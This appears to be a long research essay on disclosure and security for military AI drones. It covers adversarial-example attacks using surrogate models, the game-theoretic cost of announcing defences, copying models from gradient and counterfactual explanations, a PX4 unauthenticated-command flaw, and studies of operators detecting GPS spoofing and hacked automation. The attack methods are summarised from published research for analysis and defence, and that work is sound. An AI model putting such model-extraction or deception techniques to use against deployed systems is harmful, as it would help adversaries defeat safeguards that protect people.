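These arguments may apply less well to weapons than to ciphers, because flaws in weapons can be harder to fix. A phone maker can send out a fix overnight, but a drone in a ship's hangar may have to wait for a maintenance visit, new tests and approval, and no software update will fix a badly placed antenna. If a flaw becomes public before it is fixed, the enemy can exploit it. Hall and colleagues mention a similar argument about biosecurity, where flaws are also hard to fix and researchers are more careful about what they publish. This argument for secrecy is weaker for the long-range Ukrainian drones whose makers redesign them every four to six weeks.

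Enemies also capture weapons, and can then test them for as long as they like. Kerckhoffs started from this danger and concluded that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, though people sometimes cite the same danger as a reason to disclose less. If a fleet of drones relies on a secret design, one captured drone can expose all of them, whereas the owner can replace keys after a capture.

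Recognition software has no key or password that its owner can change when an attacker finds a weakness. If a certain pattern on a roof makes a model label a truck as a bus, it will probably do so in every drone that carries the model. Engineers have to retrain the model and test it again, and the new version may have a different weakness.

Finally, an attacker may need to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt to get past a guard drone has a 1 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. If a leaked detail raises the chance per attempt to 2 percent, the chance of at least one success rises to about 64 percent. A small advantage can therefore matter a great deal when an attacker can try repeatedly, although an attacker with that many attempts will also learn a lot without any leak.

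### A measured case: announcing a defence

Whether these arguments justify secrecy depends on how much a particular disclosure helps an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to know one fact about a civilian image-recognition model: whether its owner has defended it against adversarial examples.

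Researchers have studied attackers who cannot examine or query the target model. These attackers obtain a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and alter images until the surrogate misidentifies them, hoping that the target will too. A defended model has been made more resistant to such images by its developers, for instance by including altered images in its training.

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. The models classified pictures from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). The attacks could change each pixel only slightly, so that a person would still see the same picture.

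Attackers generally did better when the surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the nine attacks, undefended targets misclassified 77 percent of images prepared on undefended surrogates and at most 28 percent of those prepared on defended ones. Defended targets misclassified about 15 percent of images prepared on undefended surrogates and 19 to 21 percent of those prepared on defended ones. Knowing which kind of target they face would therefore help attackers choose a surrogate.

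To measure how much that knowledge helps, Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In the Nash game, attacker and defender each choose without seeing the other's choice, and either may choose at random with certain odds. In the Stackelberg game, the defender announces a choice and the attacker responds. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassifies under the VNI-FGSM attack. Higher percentages favor the attacker.

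| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Even without an attack, the undefended target models misclassified 24.22 percent of the images and the defended ones misclassified 28.34 percent. Ordinary error therefore makes up much of each error rate measured under attack.

Suppose the defender has to announce whether her model is defended. The attacker then uses a surrogate of the same type, which gets him 58.16 if the model is undefended and 36.41 if it is defended, so she announces a defended model.

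If she can keep the choice secret, she can do slightly better by occasionally using the undefended model. Let $q$ be the probability that she does. The attacker's expected result with an undefended surrogate is

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q,$$

and with a defended surrogate it is

$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q.$$

When $q$ is small, the attacker prefers the defended surrogate, and its result falls slowly as $q$ rises. If $q$ gets too large, he switches to the undefended surrogate, whose result rises quickly. The defender's best choice is the point where the two are equal:

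$$30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 - 1.57q, \qquad q = \frac{6.40}{29.72} \approx 0.2153.$$

The defender should use the undefended model 21.53 percent of the time. The attacker then gets 36.07 percent with either surrogate. If the defender has to announce a fixed choice, the attacker gets 36.41 percent, which is 0.34 percentage points more.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for every attack on both collections. Announcing made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When they let the attacker choose the best of the nine attacks, the defender was 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10. As they emphasise, the attacker gains even from this one fact, without any details of the model or the defence, but the gain is very small.

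### Publish the odds, hide the draw

Even this small disadvantage depends on the game's rule that a defender who announces anything must announce one definite choice. Without that rule, she could announce the probability of each choice and keep the result of each random draw secret.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this costs her nothing. It covers games with two players and finitely many choices, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, and $V(p,q)$ the expected percentage of misread pictures. Then

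$$\min_q \max_p V(p,q) = \max_p \min_q V(p,q).$$

On the left, the defender publishes her odds and the attacker makes his best reply; on the right, the roles are reversed. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses by publishing the odds first. In the example, an attacker who knows that the defender uses an undefended model 21.53 percent of the time still gets 36.07 from either surrogate or any mixture of the two. The 0.34 points are what the defender loses by revealing the result of the draw.

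Kerckhoffs's principle applies here too, with the odds as the method, which can be public, and the result of the draw as the key, which must stay secret. An air force could tell its legislature that about a fifth of its drones carry a different recognition model and keep secret which drones those are. If it makes a separate draw for each drone, an enemy who captures one doesn't learn which model any other drone carries. An enemy who can watch the same drone for weeks might work out which model it carries, so the force would need to repeat the draw from time to time.

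The defender also has to choose good odds. The 21.53 percent mix is best against VNI-FGSM, but an attacker might use another method. With the published figures for an attack called Admix and an undefended surrogate, the same mix gives

$$0.2153 \times 71.09 + 0.7847 \times 30.49 \approx 39.23,$$

which is nearly three points worse for the defender than always using the defended model. Against an attacker who can choose among all nine methods, Fenaux and colleagues calculate that the undefended share should be 11.73 percent. A defender who is unsure what attacks to expect may do better to use the defended model every time and say so.

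Another result in the study is much larger and favours openness. Earlier researchers had tested attacks almost entirely with undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Earlier evaluations had thus greatly underestimated how well these attacks can work against defended models. Fenaux and colleagues could discover this because other researchers had published the defended models, but attackers can also download those models and use them as surrogates.

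### From photographs to weapons

The percentages do not apply to drones. In the experiments, the attacker edited the image file. To deceive a drone, he would usually have to change the target vehicle or its surroundings, and the disguise would have to work from different angles and distances and in changing light. Many drones also carry infrared cameras or radar, which none of these tests covered. But an attacker in the field does not have to keep his changes too small for people to notice. He can cover a tank with a net, for example.

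Training data may also be harder for an attacker to get. Attackers in the experiments could use public image collections, whereas an air force can keep its pictures secret. Secrecy protects the air force less than one might expect, because the enemy owns the tanks in those pictures and can photograph them too.

The game also counts every misread picture equally, but for a drone, overlooking a tank is a very different mistake from taking an ambulance for one. An enemy who has captured a drone and extracted its model can prepare his disguise on the model itself, so he learns nothing new from an announcement that the model is defended.

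It seems safe to assume that an attacker of a military system can also prepare better if he knows what kind of model he faces. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that a defender with several dissimilar defences would gain more from mixing them in secret, but they did not test this.

### How explanations help outsiders copy a model

An attacker's ideal surrogate is an exact copy of the target. Explanations of individual decisions can help him make one.

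One common way to explain a model's output uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Software can turn these numbers into a picture that highlights the influential pixels. If a drone labels a farm truck a missile launcher, the picture might highlight the tarpaulin, which would be useful to the crew.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed how much the same numbers can give away. Take the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

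$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$, which is the entire model, so an attacker can copy it from a single explanation that shows the gradient. For images of 784 pixels, an attacker who sees only the model's answers needs 784 of them.

Neural networks are harder to copy, but a common type with one hidden layer behaves like a simple model within each of many regions of its input space. When two nearby inputs have different gradients, a copier can use the difference to work out one of the hidden units. Milli and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the weights, a copier can recover a network of $h$ hidden units with roughly $h \log h$ queries, however many pixels the images have.

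They also tested larger networks, for which they had no such proof, by training a copy to match both the target's answers and its gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two bigger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients to make a clearer picture gave almost no protection. Even when the copier had no realistic images and sent random noise to the digit network, the copy reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, but only 71 percent after 10,000 without.

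Other researchers tried counterfactual explanations, which show a similar input that would have received a different answer. For the farm truck, this might be the same truck with a shorter tarpaulin. Such an example helps a copier find the boundary between two labels, because it lies just across it. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used these examples to build accurate copies with few queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that in one test on tabular data, their copy agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time after 1,000 queries.

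*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) extends this work to models that classify networks of connected points, such as molecules, and finds that explanations help a copier most when he can make only a few queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) calculates how many counterfactuals a copier needs to recover a simple model. The number depends partly on how the system measures the distance between inputs.

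Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no kind of explanation is always unsafe. They also point out that switching off explanations may not stop an attacker, who can sometimes build them from the model's outputs or steal a report meant for someone else.

Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, studied an attack in which explanations of a model's decisions mattered surprisingly little. The attack targeted models that classify rows of data, such as medical records, and used two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, which rank the features that most influenced a decision. When the researchers chose features at random instead, the attack generally worked about as well.

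LIME also reports the range in which each value falls, and the edges of those ranges improved the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME calculates the edges from background data, not from the model, so attackers with similar data can calculate them themselves. On data with continuous values, an attack that used no explanations beat the earlier explanation-guided attack by 7 points. Magara and colleagues limit their conclusion to the default settings of these two tools and to models of tabular data, so it doesn't contradict the findings on gradients.

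In nearly all of these experiments, the copier can choose inputs and receive as many answers as the query limit allows. An enemy soldier can't normally send pictures to a drone and read its explanations. He would need a working captured drone with its diagnostic functions open, or access to a computer that runs the same model. Copying can also take many queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack without real images that needed 2.5 million queries even with gradients, which cut the number to an eighth.

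A public report that explains one wrongful strike in words carries far less risk than a test system on which a contractor or ally can request unlimited gradients. The report covers a single input, which the enemy did not choose, and leaves out the raw numbers. A force can limit the number of requests to the test system and the precision of its answers without taking explanations away from the crew.

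### Open autopilots at war

Ukraine used an open-source autopilot in one of the best-known drone attacks of its war with Russia, which suggests that publishing a design does not always help the enemy more than the owner. In June 2025, in an operation known as Spider's Web, Ukraine's security service smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in modified shipping containers on trucks and launched them against air bases. The drones used ArduPilot to follow their flight paths, according to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. Ukraine says the operation destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft.

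ArduPilot began as a hobby project. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes a comment by Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Ukraine benefited from nearly two decades of other people's work on keeping small aircraft stable and on course. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes how the software let the drones continue along their paths autonomously.

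Anyone in Russia could have read the autopilot's code before the attack, but the code did not contain the plan. Ukraine kept the plan secret for 18 months, according to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025). Chatham House cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to hit the planes' weak spots. Ukraine had no reason to publish those aim points, and if Russian commanders had known them, they could have tried to cover them. Using a public method while keeping the plans secret is close to what Kerckhoffs advised.

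Russian engineers, like Ukrainian ones, can download ArduPilot, build it into their drones and search it for flaws. So can an armed group that could never have written an autopilot. OpenUK calls cheap, accessible technology a force multiplier for the outgunned, and compares its spread to that of 3-D-printed guns, which governments may find impossible to track. Publishing a design can therefore do harm even if it exposes no weakness in the owner's drones, because it gives other people a weapon they lacked. A force can't prevent this by keeping its own version of an open autopilot secret, since the original remains public.

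CYVIATION, an outside aviation security company, found a flaw in PX4, another widely used open autopilot. In March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about the flaw, as DroneDJ's *Major PX4 drone software vulnerability raises hijacking concerns* reports. PX4 exchanges commands and telemetry in a format called MAVLink, which by default does not require senders to prove their identity. Anyone who can reach that connection can send commands, including one that opens direct access to the drone's computer. GCVE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the possible technical impact as total but lists no known exploitation at the time.

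The remedy was already built into PX4, which can sign its messages with a secret key. Once the owner turns signing on, the drone rejects unsigned commands. An enemy who knows exactly how the signing works still cannot forge a command without the key. NIST links to PX4's public instructions for turning signing on.

Attackers could learn from the advisory what to try, just as owners could learn what to fix. Any drone whose owner missed the news became a somewhat easier target, and a force that needs months to change a setting across its fleet could reasonably object to the advisory's publication. But attackers could have found the insecure default before CYVIATION reported it, and owners could not protect themselves from a problem they didn't know about. Keeping DroneID proprietary did not make DJI's system safer, since outsiders could still read its broadcasts.

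### Sorting what to disclose

In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) advise designers to consider who a system should be transparent to and what those people should be told. For a military system, this means weighing how much a fact would help an attacker against how much it would help the system's supervisors. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above and may not hold for a particular weapon.

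| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Design principles | Low if protection depends on keys or proofs; higher if it depends on ignorance | High: shows what the system should and should not be able to do |
| Overall test results | Low | High: shows whether the system is good enough to use |
| Test results by condition | High: shows when and how to hide | High for commanders and testers; lower for legislators |
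| Model weights | Very high: lets an attacker prepare deceptions on the exact model | High for specialist testers; low for almost everyone else |
| Thresholds | High: shows how far a disguise must go | High: shows which errors the force has chosen to accept |
| Current weaknesses | Very high until someone fixes them | Very high for people who can repair the system or stop using it |

Design principles are the easiest to release. Telling a legislature that a drone accepts only signed commands, or that its camera software cannot reach the flight controls, gives an enemy little help. If engineers object that publishing such a principle would make the drone unsafe, the legislature learns that the drone's security depends on keeping the design secret. The same principles are a natural starting point for states that want to check each other's weapons.

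Releasing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, also fairly clearly helps attackers more than legislators. An attacker can use the weights to test disguises in private, but a legislator can do almost nothing with millions of numbers. Hall and colleagues warn that weights may also expose some of the training data.

Whether publishing test results helps an attacker depends on how detailed they are. Suppose a drone recognises 90 percent of missile launchers overall but only 40 percent of those under wet camouflage nets. The overall figure helps a legislator decide whether to pay for the drone. A commander needs the lower figure to know when not to rely on it, but an enemy who learned it could hide launchers under wet nets. Publishing only the average keeps the lower figure secret but can also conceal a serious failure, so somebody independent needs to see the detailed results.

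Deciding whether to disclose a threshold is harder. If the software alerts the crew only when it is at least 90 percent sure that it has found a launcher, an enemy who knows this and has a good surrogate could adjust a disguise until the score dropped to 85. But the threshold also determines how many farm trucks the software will report as launchers, and the public has an interest in that decision. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people game a measure once they know it matters, and the researchers know of no good parallel in computer security. A force could publish the error rates without the threshold. It could also change the threshold more easily than it could retrain the model, but the error rates would change too, and testers would have to measure them again.

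For current weaknesses, coordinated disclosure, which delays publication until a repair is available, works well when the repair is quick, as it was for PX4 owners who only had to turn on signing. If the repair takes five years, the weakness stays secret for five years, and crews may meanwhile fly the drone in conditions in which it fails. The force can warn them, but an enemy who intercepts an order not to fly the drone in snow learns nearly as much as they would from a published report.

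## How operators judge a machine that may have been hacked

Even a crew that knows a drone's weaknesses may have to work out in flight whether an enemy is exploiting one. Suppose the drone drifts west of its route. The cause could be wind, a failing sensor, a software bug or spoofing, and the operator may have a minute to choose between carrying on, taking manual control and bringing the drone home.

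### Why an attack is harder to recognise than a fault

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) compares a cyber attack with a leak in an airliner's hydraulic system. When there is a leak, the pilots get an alert that the pressure is low, and they can expect another about the fluid level. They know which controls will become slower, and they have a checklist. During a cyber attack, they don't know whether the readings are true, whether the checklist applies or what will go wrong next. An attacker who knows the checklist can even use it to manipulate the crew.

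Faults also tend to be unrelated, which makes them easier to catch. Suppose two navigation sensors each give a badly wrong position on one flight in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong on the same flight about once in a million, and even then they will hardly ever give the same wrong position. A crew can therefore believe two sensors that agree. This reasoning fails if an attacker controls a computer that both readings pass through, because he can make them agree.

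A hacked machine can also appear to be working normally. In the best-known case, an industrial one, Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while feeding recordings of normal readings to the control room. The engineers could not rely on the plentiful information they had about the centrifuges because the worm controlled it.

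Explanations are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the operator's screen shows the message "turning north to avoid a jammer". An attacker could have fed the navigation software false data, so that the message accurately reports the software's reason for turning, but the reason is wrong. Or the attacker could have altered the program that writes the messages, so that it gives a plausible reason unrelated to the turn. The operator would see the same message in both cases, and also if there really were a jammer.

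Researchers who study trust between colleagues distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate breaches. In *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation*, a presentation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Clark (2018) points out that researchers have studied how people react to automation's mistakes but have rarely studied deliberate breaches, because machines seemed incapable of them. A hacker can now produce the effect of a deliberate breach. An operator who has learned to forgive a drone's occasional errors may keep forgiving them after an enemy starts causing them.

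### An alarm that misses the attack

One remedy is a separate program that watches for attacks and warns the operator. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested such a program, called a sentinel, with 32 Air Force officers. Each officer supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle through eight mission scenarios. The sentinel reported a real attack in some scenarios, missed one in others, and raised a false alarm in the rest.

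When the sentinel missed an attack, the officers still became more suspicious. They looked for more information and took longer to respond, but their reactions varied widely. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2 percent of the responses as less desirable and counted 21.9 percent as over-reliance on the system. If those categories don't overlap, about three in five responses avoided both problems. False alarms did much less harm, with 95.3 percent of responses rated highly desirable. The percentages would fit 64 responses in each situation, or two from each officer, in which case the counts would be 11, 14 and 61.

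The officers became more suspicious when an alert accompanied an actual attack, but not when there was an alert alone. A related dissertation, Gay's *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that an alert can prompt operators to search more widely, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. This would explain why the false alarms did so little harm, since the officers would have looked, found nothing wrong and carried on.

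Suspicious officers performed worse overall on a measure that combined decision quality and speed. But a confusing scenario makes people suspicious and also makes the right decision harder to find, so suspicious officers could perform worse even if suspicion helped. Gay and colleagues reasonably point to training. The military normally teaches operators to trust their equipment, and an officer with no practice in doubting it may not know what to do when he becomes suspicious.

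Attackers could also target the sentinel itself, according to an account of the sentinel research published by AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics. They could make it miss intrusions, report false ones or reconfigure the vehicle wrongly. The developers responded partly by making such attacks harder. One design under development checks that a critical change, such as switching the vehicle to another mode, has gone through the steps the chain of command requires. An attacker could change the mode unnoticed only by breaking into the vehicle and the computers that handle those steps at the same time.

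A later project used a simulated surveillance drone and pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology, who had to choose how to recover from an attack. Some options were better but slower, so the pilots had to weigh them against the mission. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that such training teaches operators to keep an appropriate level of suspicion even without an alert. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open how much suspicion is appropriate, and operators who investigate every minor disturbance will have less time for surveillance.

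### A vague warning in the cockpit

Gontar and colleagues tested how a warning affects pilots who cannot easily confirm it. They had 21 qualified pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. The pilots had to turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For about half of them, the researchers manipulated the beacon's signal so that the cockpit needle swung round eight miles before the beacon, as it normally does when an aircraft passes overhead. Trusting the needle would make a pilot turn much too early.

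Every pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. The warning came from an air traffic controller, who said the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and then forbade further radio communication.

| Situation | Pilots who turned correctly | Average workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24.10 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 36.95 |
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 48.90 |
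| Attack, correct warning | 7 of 10 | 41.65 |

Pilots who faced an attack without a warning rated their trust in the system at 3.95 out of 7, compared with 5.49 among pilots who were not attacked. Some of that lost trust was probably misplaced, because the manipulated beacon was on the ground and the aircraft's own equipment was working. These pilots also spent only about 35 percent of their viewing time in the first 25 seconds on the basic flying instruments, compared with 60 percent for the others, as they puzzled over the navigation displays while flying the aircraft by hand.

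The warning halved the number of wrong turns under attack, from six to three, but a false warning caused three wrong turns where there had been none. Taken at face value, these results say how accurate such a warning needs to be. If a fraction $p$ of warnings are true, the warning prevents wrong turns at a rate of $0.30p$ and causes them at a rate of $0.27(1-p)$. It does more good than harm only if

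$$0.30p > 0.27(1-p), \qquad p > 0.48,$$

so roughly half of the warnings would have to be true. Nobody should set an alarm by this number. The differences that the warning made within each group were not statistically significant, and in real life some wrong turns matter far more than others. The groups were also badly matched despite random assignment, since the attacked pilots averaged about 6,060 flight hours and the others about 950.

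Still, false alarms did Gay's officers little harm, while a false alarm sent three of the eleven pilots the wrong way. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that the controller told the pilots to doubt their instruments without saying which one, then took away the easiest way to find out. The pilots could have tuned in other beacons or descended below the clouds to look at the ground, but they were already busy.

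In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave pilots no warning. Thirty student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University flew a simulated light aircraft through three scenarios with falsified displays. In one, false headings and distances could lead them to the wrong airport in Fort Myers. In another, a false heading pointed towards the wrong runway on approach to Tampa. In the third, the airspeed reading fell to zero shortly after take-off.

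The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners took 52.3 seconds and the most advanced group took 42.0 seconds. More experienced students also handled the problem better, but experience did not help them identify the cause. Every participant appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. According to the model of deception that Gontar and colleagues use, people compare what they see with what they expect, think of possible reasons for a mismatch, and test them, so someone who does not consider an attack will not test for one.

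In the Fort Myers scenario, the simulator could not falsify the moving map on the screen next to the main flight display, so any student who compared the two would have seen the aircraft leaving its route. But across the three scenarios, the students gave about 71 percent of their attention to the main flight data. Those who concentrated on it most tended to be slower to notice a problem, though the link was weak.

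Durieux and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. It had no comparison flights without spoofing, and a researcher timed the students' gaze with a stopwatch. The airspeed scenarios are odd tests of GPS spoofing, because an aircraft normally measures airspeed from air pressure. They are more useful as tests of what happens when someone falsifies a cockpit display. Drone crews are in an even harder position, since they have no window and cannot feel the aircraft move.

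### Comparing the camera with the map

An operator can check a drone's reported position against its camera feed. If the map puts the drone over a motorway junction but the video shows a lake, the reported position is wrong. Researchers at Duke University built a simulator, RESCHU-SA, to find out whether operators could catch GPS spoofing this way while doing another job.

Thirty-six volunteers aged 19 to 34 each ran two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. They regularly had to steer the drones around hazard areas and count road intersections in the video. Occasionally, a message warned that a particular drone might have been hacked. The operator could then open its camera, compare the view with the map, and either carry on or override the drone and send it home. Each person received fifteen warnings, seven of which were false.

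The volunteers had a short practice session but no special training in detecting attacks. They recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false alarms. In 65 percent of the sessions, they judged more than 80 percent of the warnings correctly. Twelve volunteers lost at least one drone.

Checking for attacks did not seem to hurt the main task of counting intersections. People who spent longer checking counted about as accurately as everyone else, but those who spent longer counting caught fewer attacks. Supervising six drones instead of three did not measurably reduce attack detection, but damage from hazard areas more than tripled. Longer checks were less accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that early decisions are better. A simpler explanation is that hard cases take longer and people get more of them wrong.

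The check works better in some places than others. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, analysed 641 location checks from the experiment. Operators compared road patterns in 59.3 percent of them and were wrong 15.0 percent of the time. They were wrong more often when they used terrain, such as a coastline (20.4 percent), or distinctive buildings (19.3 percent). Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, modelled the sequence of operators' actions and found two dominant ways of working, which did not differ significantly in how many attacks operators caught. A force could probably let operators check in the way that suits them as long as there is something on the ground to recognise, but checking would be much harder over open sea, desert or cloud.

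The 78 percent figure also needs care because each attack in the experiment was followed 10 to 20 seconds later by a warning that named the drone, so the volunteers never had to notice an attack unaided. About half the warnings were true, and at that rate a drone that an operator judged hacked had been hacked about 85 percent of the time. If only one warning in twenty were true in service and operators performed just as well, then out of 1,000 warnings they would send home 39 of the 50 hacked drones and 152 sound ones. Only about a fifth of the drones sent home would have been hacked. An enemy who learned to trigger the warnings could pull drones off a mission without hacking any of them.

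### Checking for a slow drift

The simulated attacks turned the drone abruptly by 30 to 60 degrees, but a more careful attacker would divert it gradually. Elfar and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises enough sensors can add errors so small at each step that automatic detectors miss them. Many detectors check for a sudden conflict between the drone's previous and current positions. A drone pulled sideways at one metre a second produces no such conflict, but after ten minutes it is 600 metres off course, and the camera may show a different neighbourhood from the one on the map. Comparing the camera view with the map is a useful backup to software because it can reveal the accumulated error.

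Requests for checks have to be timed carefully, because too many would tire the operator and a check over featureless fields is nearly useless. Elfar and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the drone and an attacker. The drone follows what it calculates to be its route, but the attacker can slightly change the direction of each step. If the drone tries to go north, for instance, the attacker can make it go north, north-west or north-east. The software cannot detect which direction the attacker chose until a check succeeds, so it has to plan for every possibility.

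To plan, it needs the chance that a person will judge a given pair of places correctly. Elfar and colleagues showed volunteers 100 pairs of views, asked how similar they looked, and trained a model on the answers. Let $s$ be the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how readily people take the two views for the same place. The chance of a correct check is then

$$f = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the drone is where the map shows it,} \\ 1-s & \text{if it is somewhere else.} \end{cases}$$

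The operator will probably approve a false position if a spoofer leads the drone from one grid of suburban streets to another, where $s$ is high, but will probably catch a diversion from the suburbs to a harbour, where $s$ is low. The software uses these estimates to plan routes over places that are easy to tell apart, and it advises the operator when to look, within a limit on workload.

All of this relies on the video being genuine, as it was by design in the experiments. A real attacker who controlled the drone's computer could replay old footage or cut the link, and many drones under jamming have no video to check. The method works well against a false satellite signal because the camera doesn't use the satellites, but it could fail completely against an intruder who has reached both the navigation and video software. Isolated software compartments like those of the HACMS helicopter would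 help, because breaking into one would not give an attacker access to the other.

### Showing the operator the machine's reasoning

Another line of research tries to help operators by showing them more of what the automation is doing. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts this information into three levels. Take command software that sends a drone to look at a bridge:

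- Level 1 covers what the software is doing and what it wants to achieve: drone 4 is going to photograph the bridge.
- Level 2 adds its reasons: drone 4 has the most fuel and carries an infrared camera.
- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen: the drone should arrive in 12 minutes, with some risk of losing its link on the way.

Researchers test displays with different levels of transparency by giving people advice they can accept or reject. They want to know whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice, how quickly they decide, and how hard they have to work. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission, at three levels of transparency. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues used a similar setup for defending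 a base in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). Bhaskara reviewed such studies for Australia's defence science organisation in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

Some reviews associate greater transparency with more accurate use of automation, without increases in time or workload. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), greater transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. Participants also received feedback intended to calibrate their trust, but it did not make their use of the automation more accurate, so transparency seems to have helped them more than feedback did.

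Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who completed a thesis on transparency at the University of Toronto in 2023, combined ten studies statistically, and the result did not support the claim that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. The term covers many kinds of display, and the average may hide some that work well and others that clutter the screen. A force that buys a "transparent" control station should therefore test that display with its own crews.

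These experiments study automation that may be mistaken. We can learn much less from them about automation that an enemy controls, because they assume that no one is manipulating what the display shows. A spoofed drone can still display complete information at all three levels. It can show that it is heading to the bridge, has enough fuel and will arrive in 12 minutes, all correctly inferred from a false position. A better explanation would then seem to give the operator more reason not to intervene.

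USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 24 Army aviators work with transparent and opaque automation displays, and varied whether they handed tasks to the automation voluntarily or were forced to. It would not be difficult to add a detailed, plausible but false display to this experiment and measure how much worse off aviators are with a false explanation than with none.

Level 3 information could still help against an attacker if the operator can test it. If the software predicts that the drone will reach the bridge in 12 minutes, the operator can check the camera at that time. If no bridge is there, the operator has evidence that something is wrong. The reasons at Level 2 are usually much harder to test from a control station, because the fuel reading and the sensor list come from the same drone.

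### Trust built through training

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, doubts that transparency is the right foundation for trust. Soldiers trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. They also trust military dogs, which are opaque and sometimes disobedient, because handlers train with them, learn their habits and get a feel for when one is likely to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI weapons should see themselves as handlers too.

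This would change much of how armies prepare crews. A handler would watch engineers train the AI, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system to learn its limits. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to "take off the leash" and would answer for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians with repairs and have some say in retraining.

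Wood thinks explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well, but they may also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. He also argues that a system that gives some wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he distinguishes trust that something is capable and reliable from trust that it is sincere and ethical. Repeated testing can support trust in a drone's reliability, but it is unclear what it would mean for a drone to be sincere.

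PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research by the US Air Force and two contractors on the "pull-down effect", in which distrust of one component lowers trust in the whole system. Experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that they can avoid the effect. Whether they should avoid it depends on why a drone is unreliable. If one drone has a bent propeller, the others are probably fine, but if an enemy has exploited software that they all share, one bad drone is a good reason to worry about the rest.

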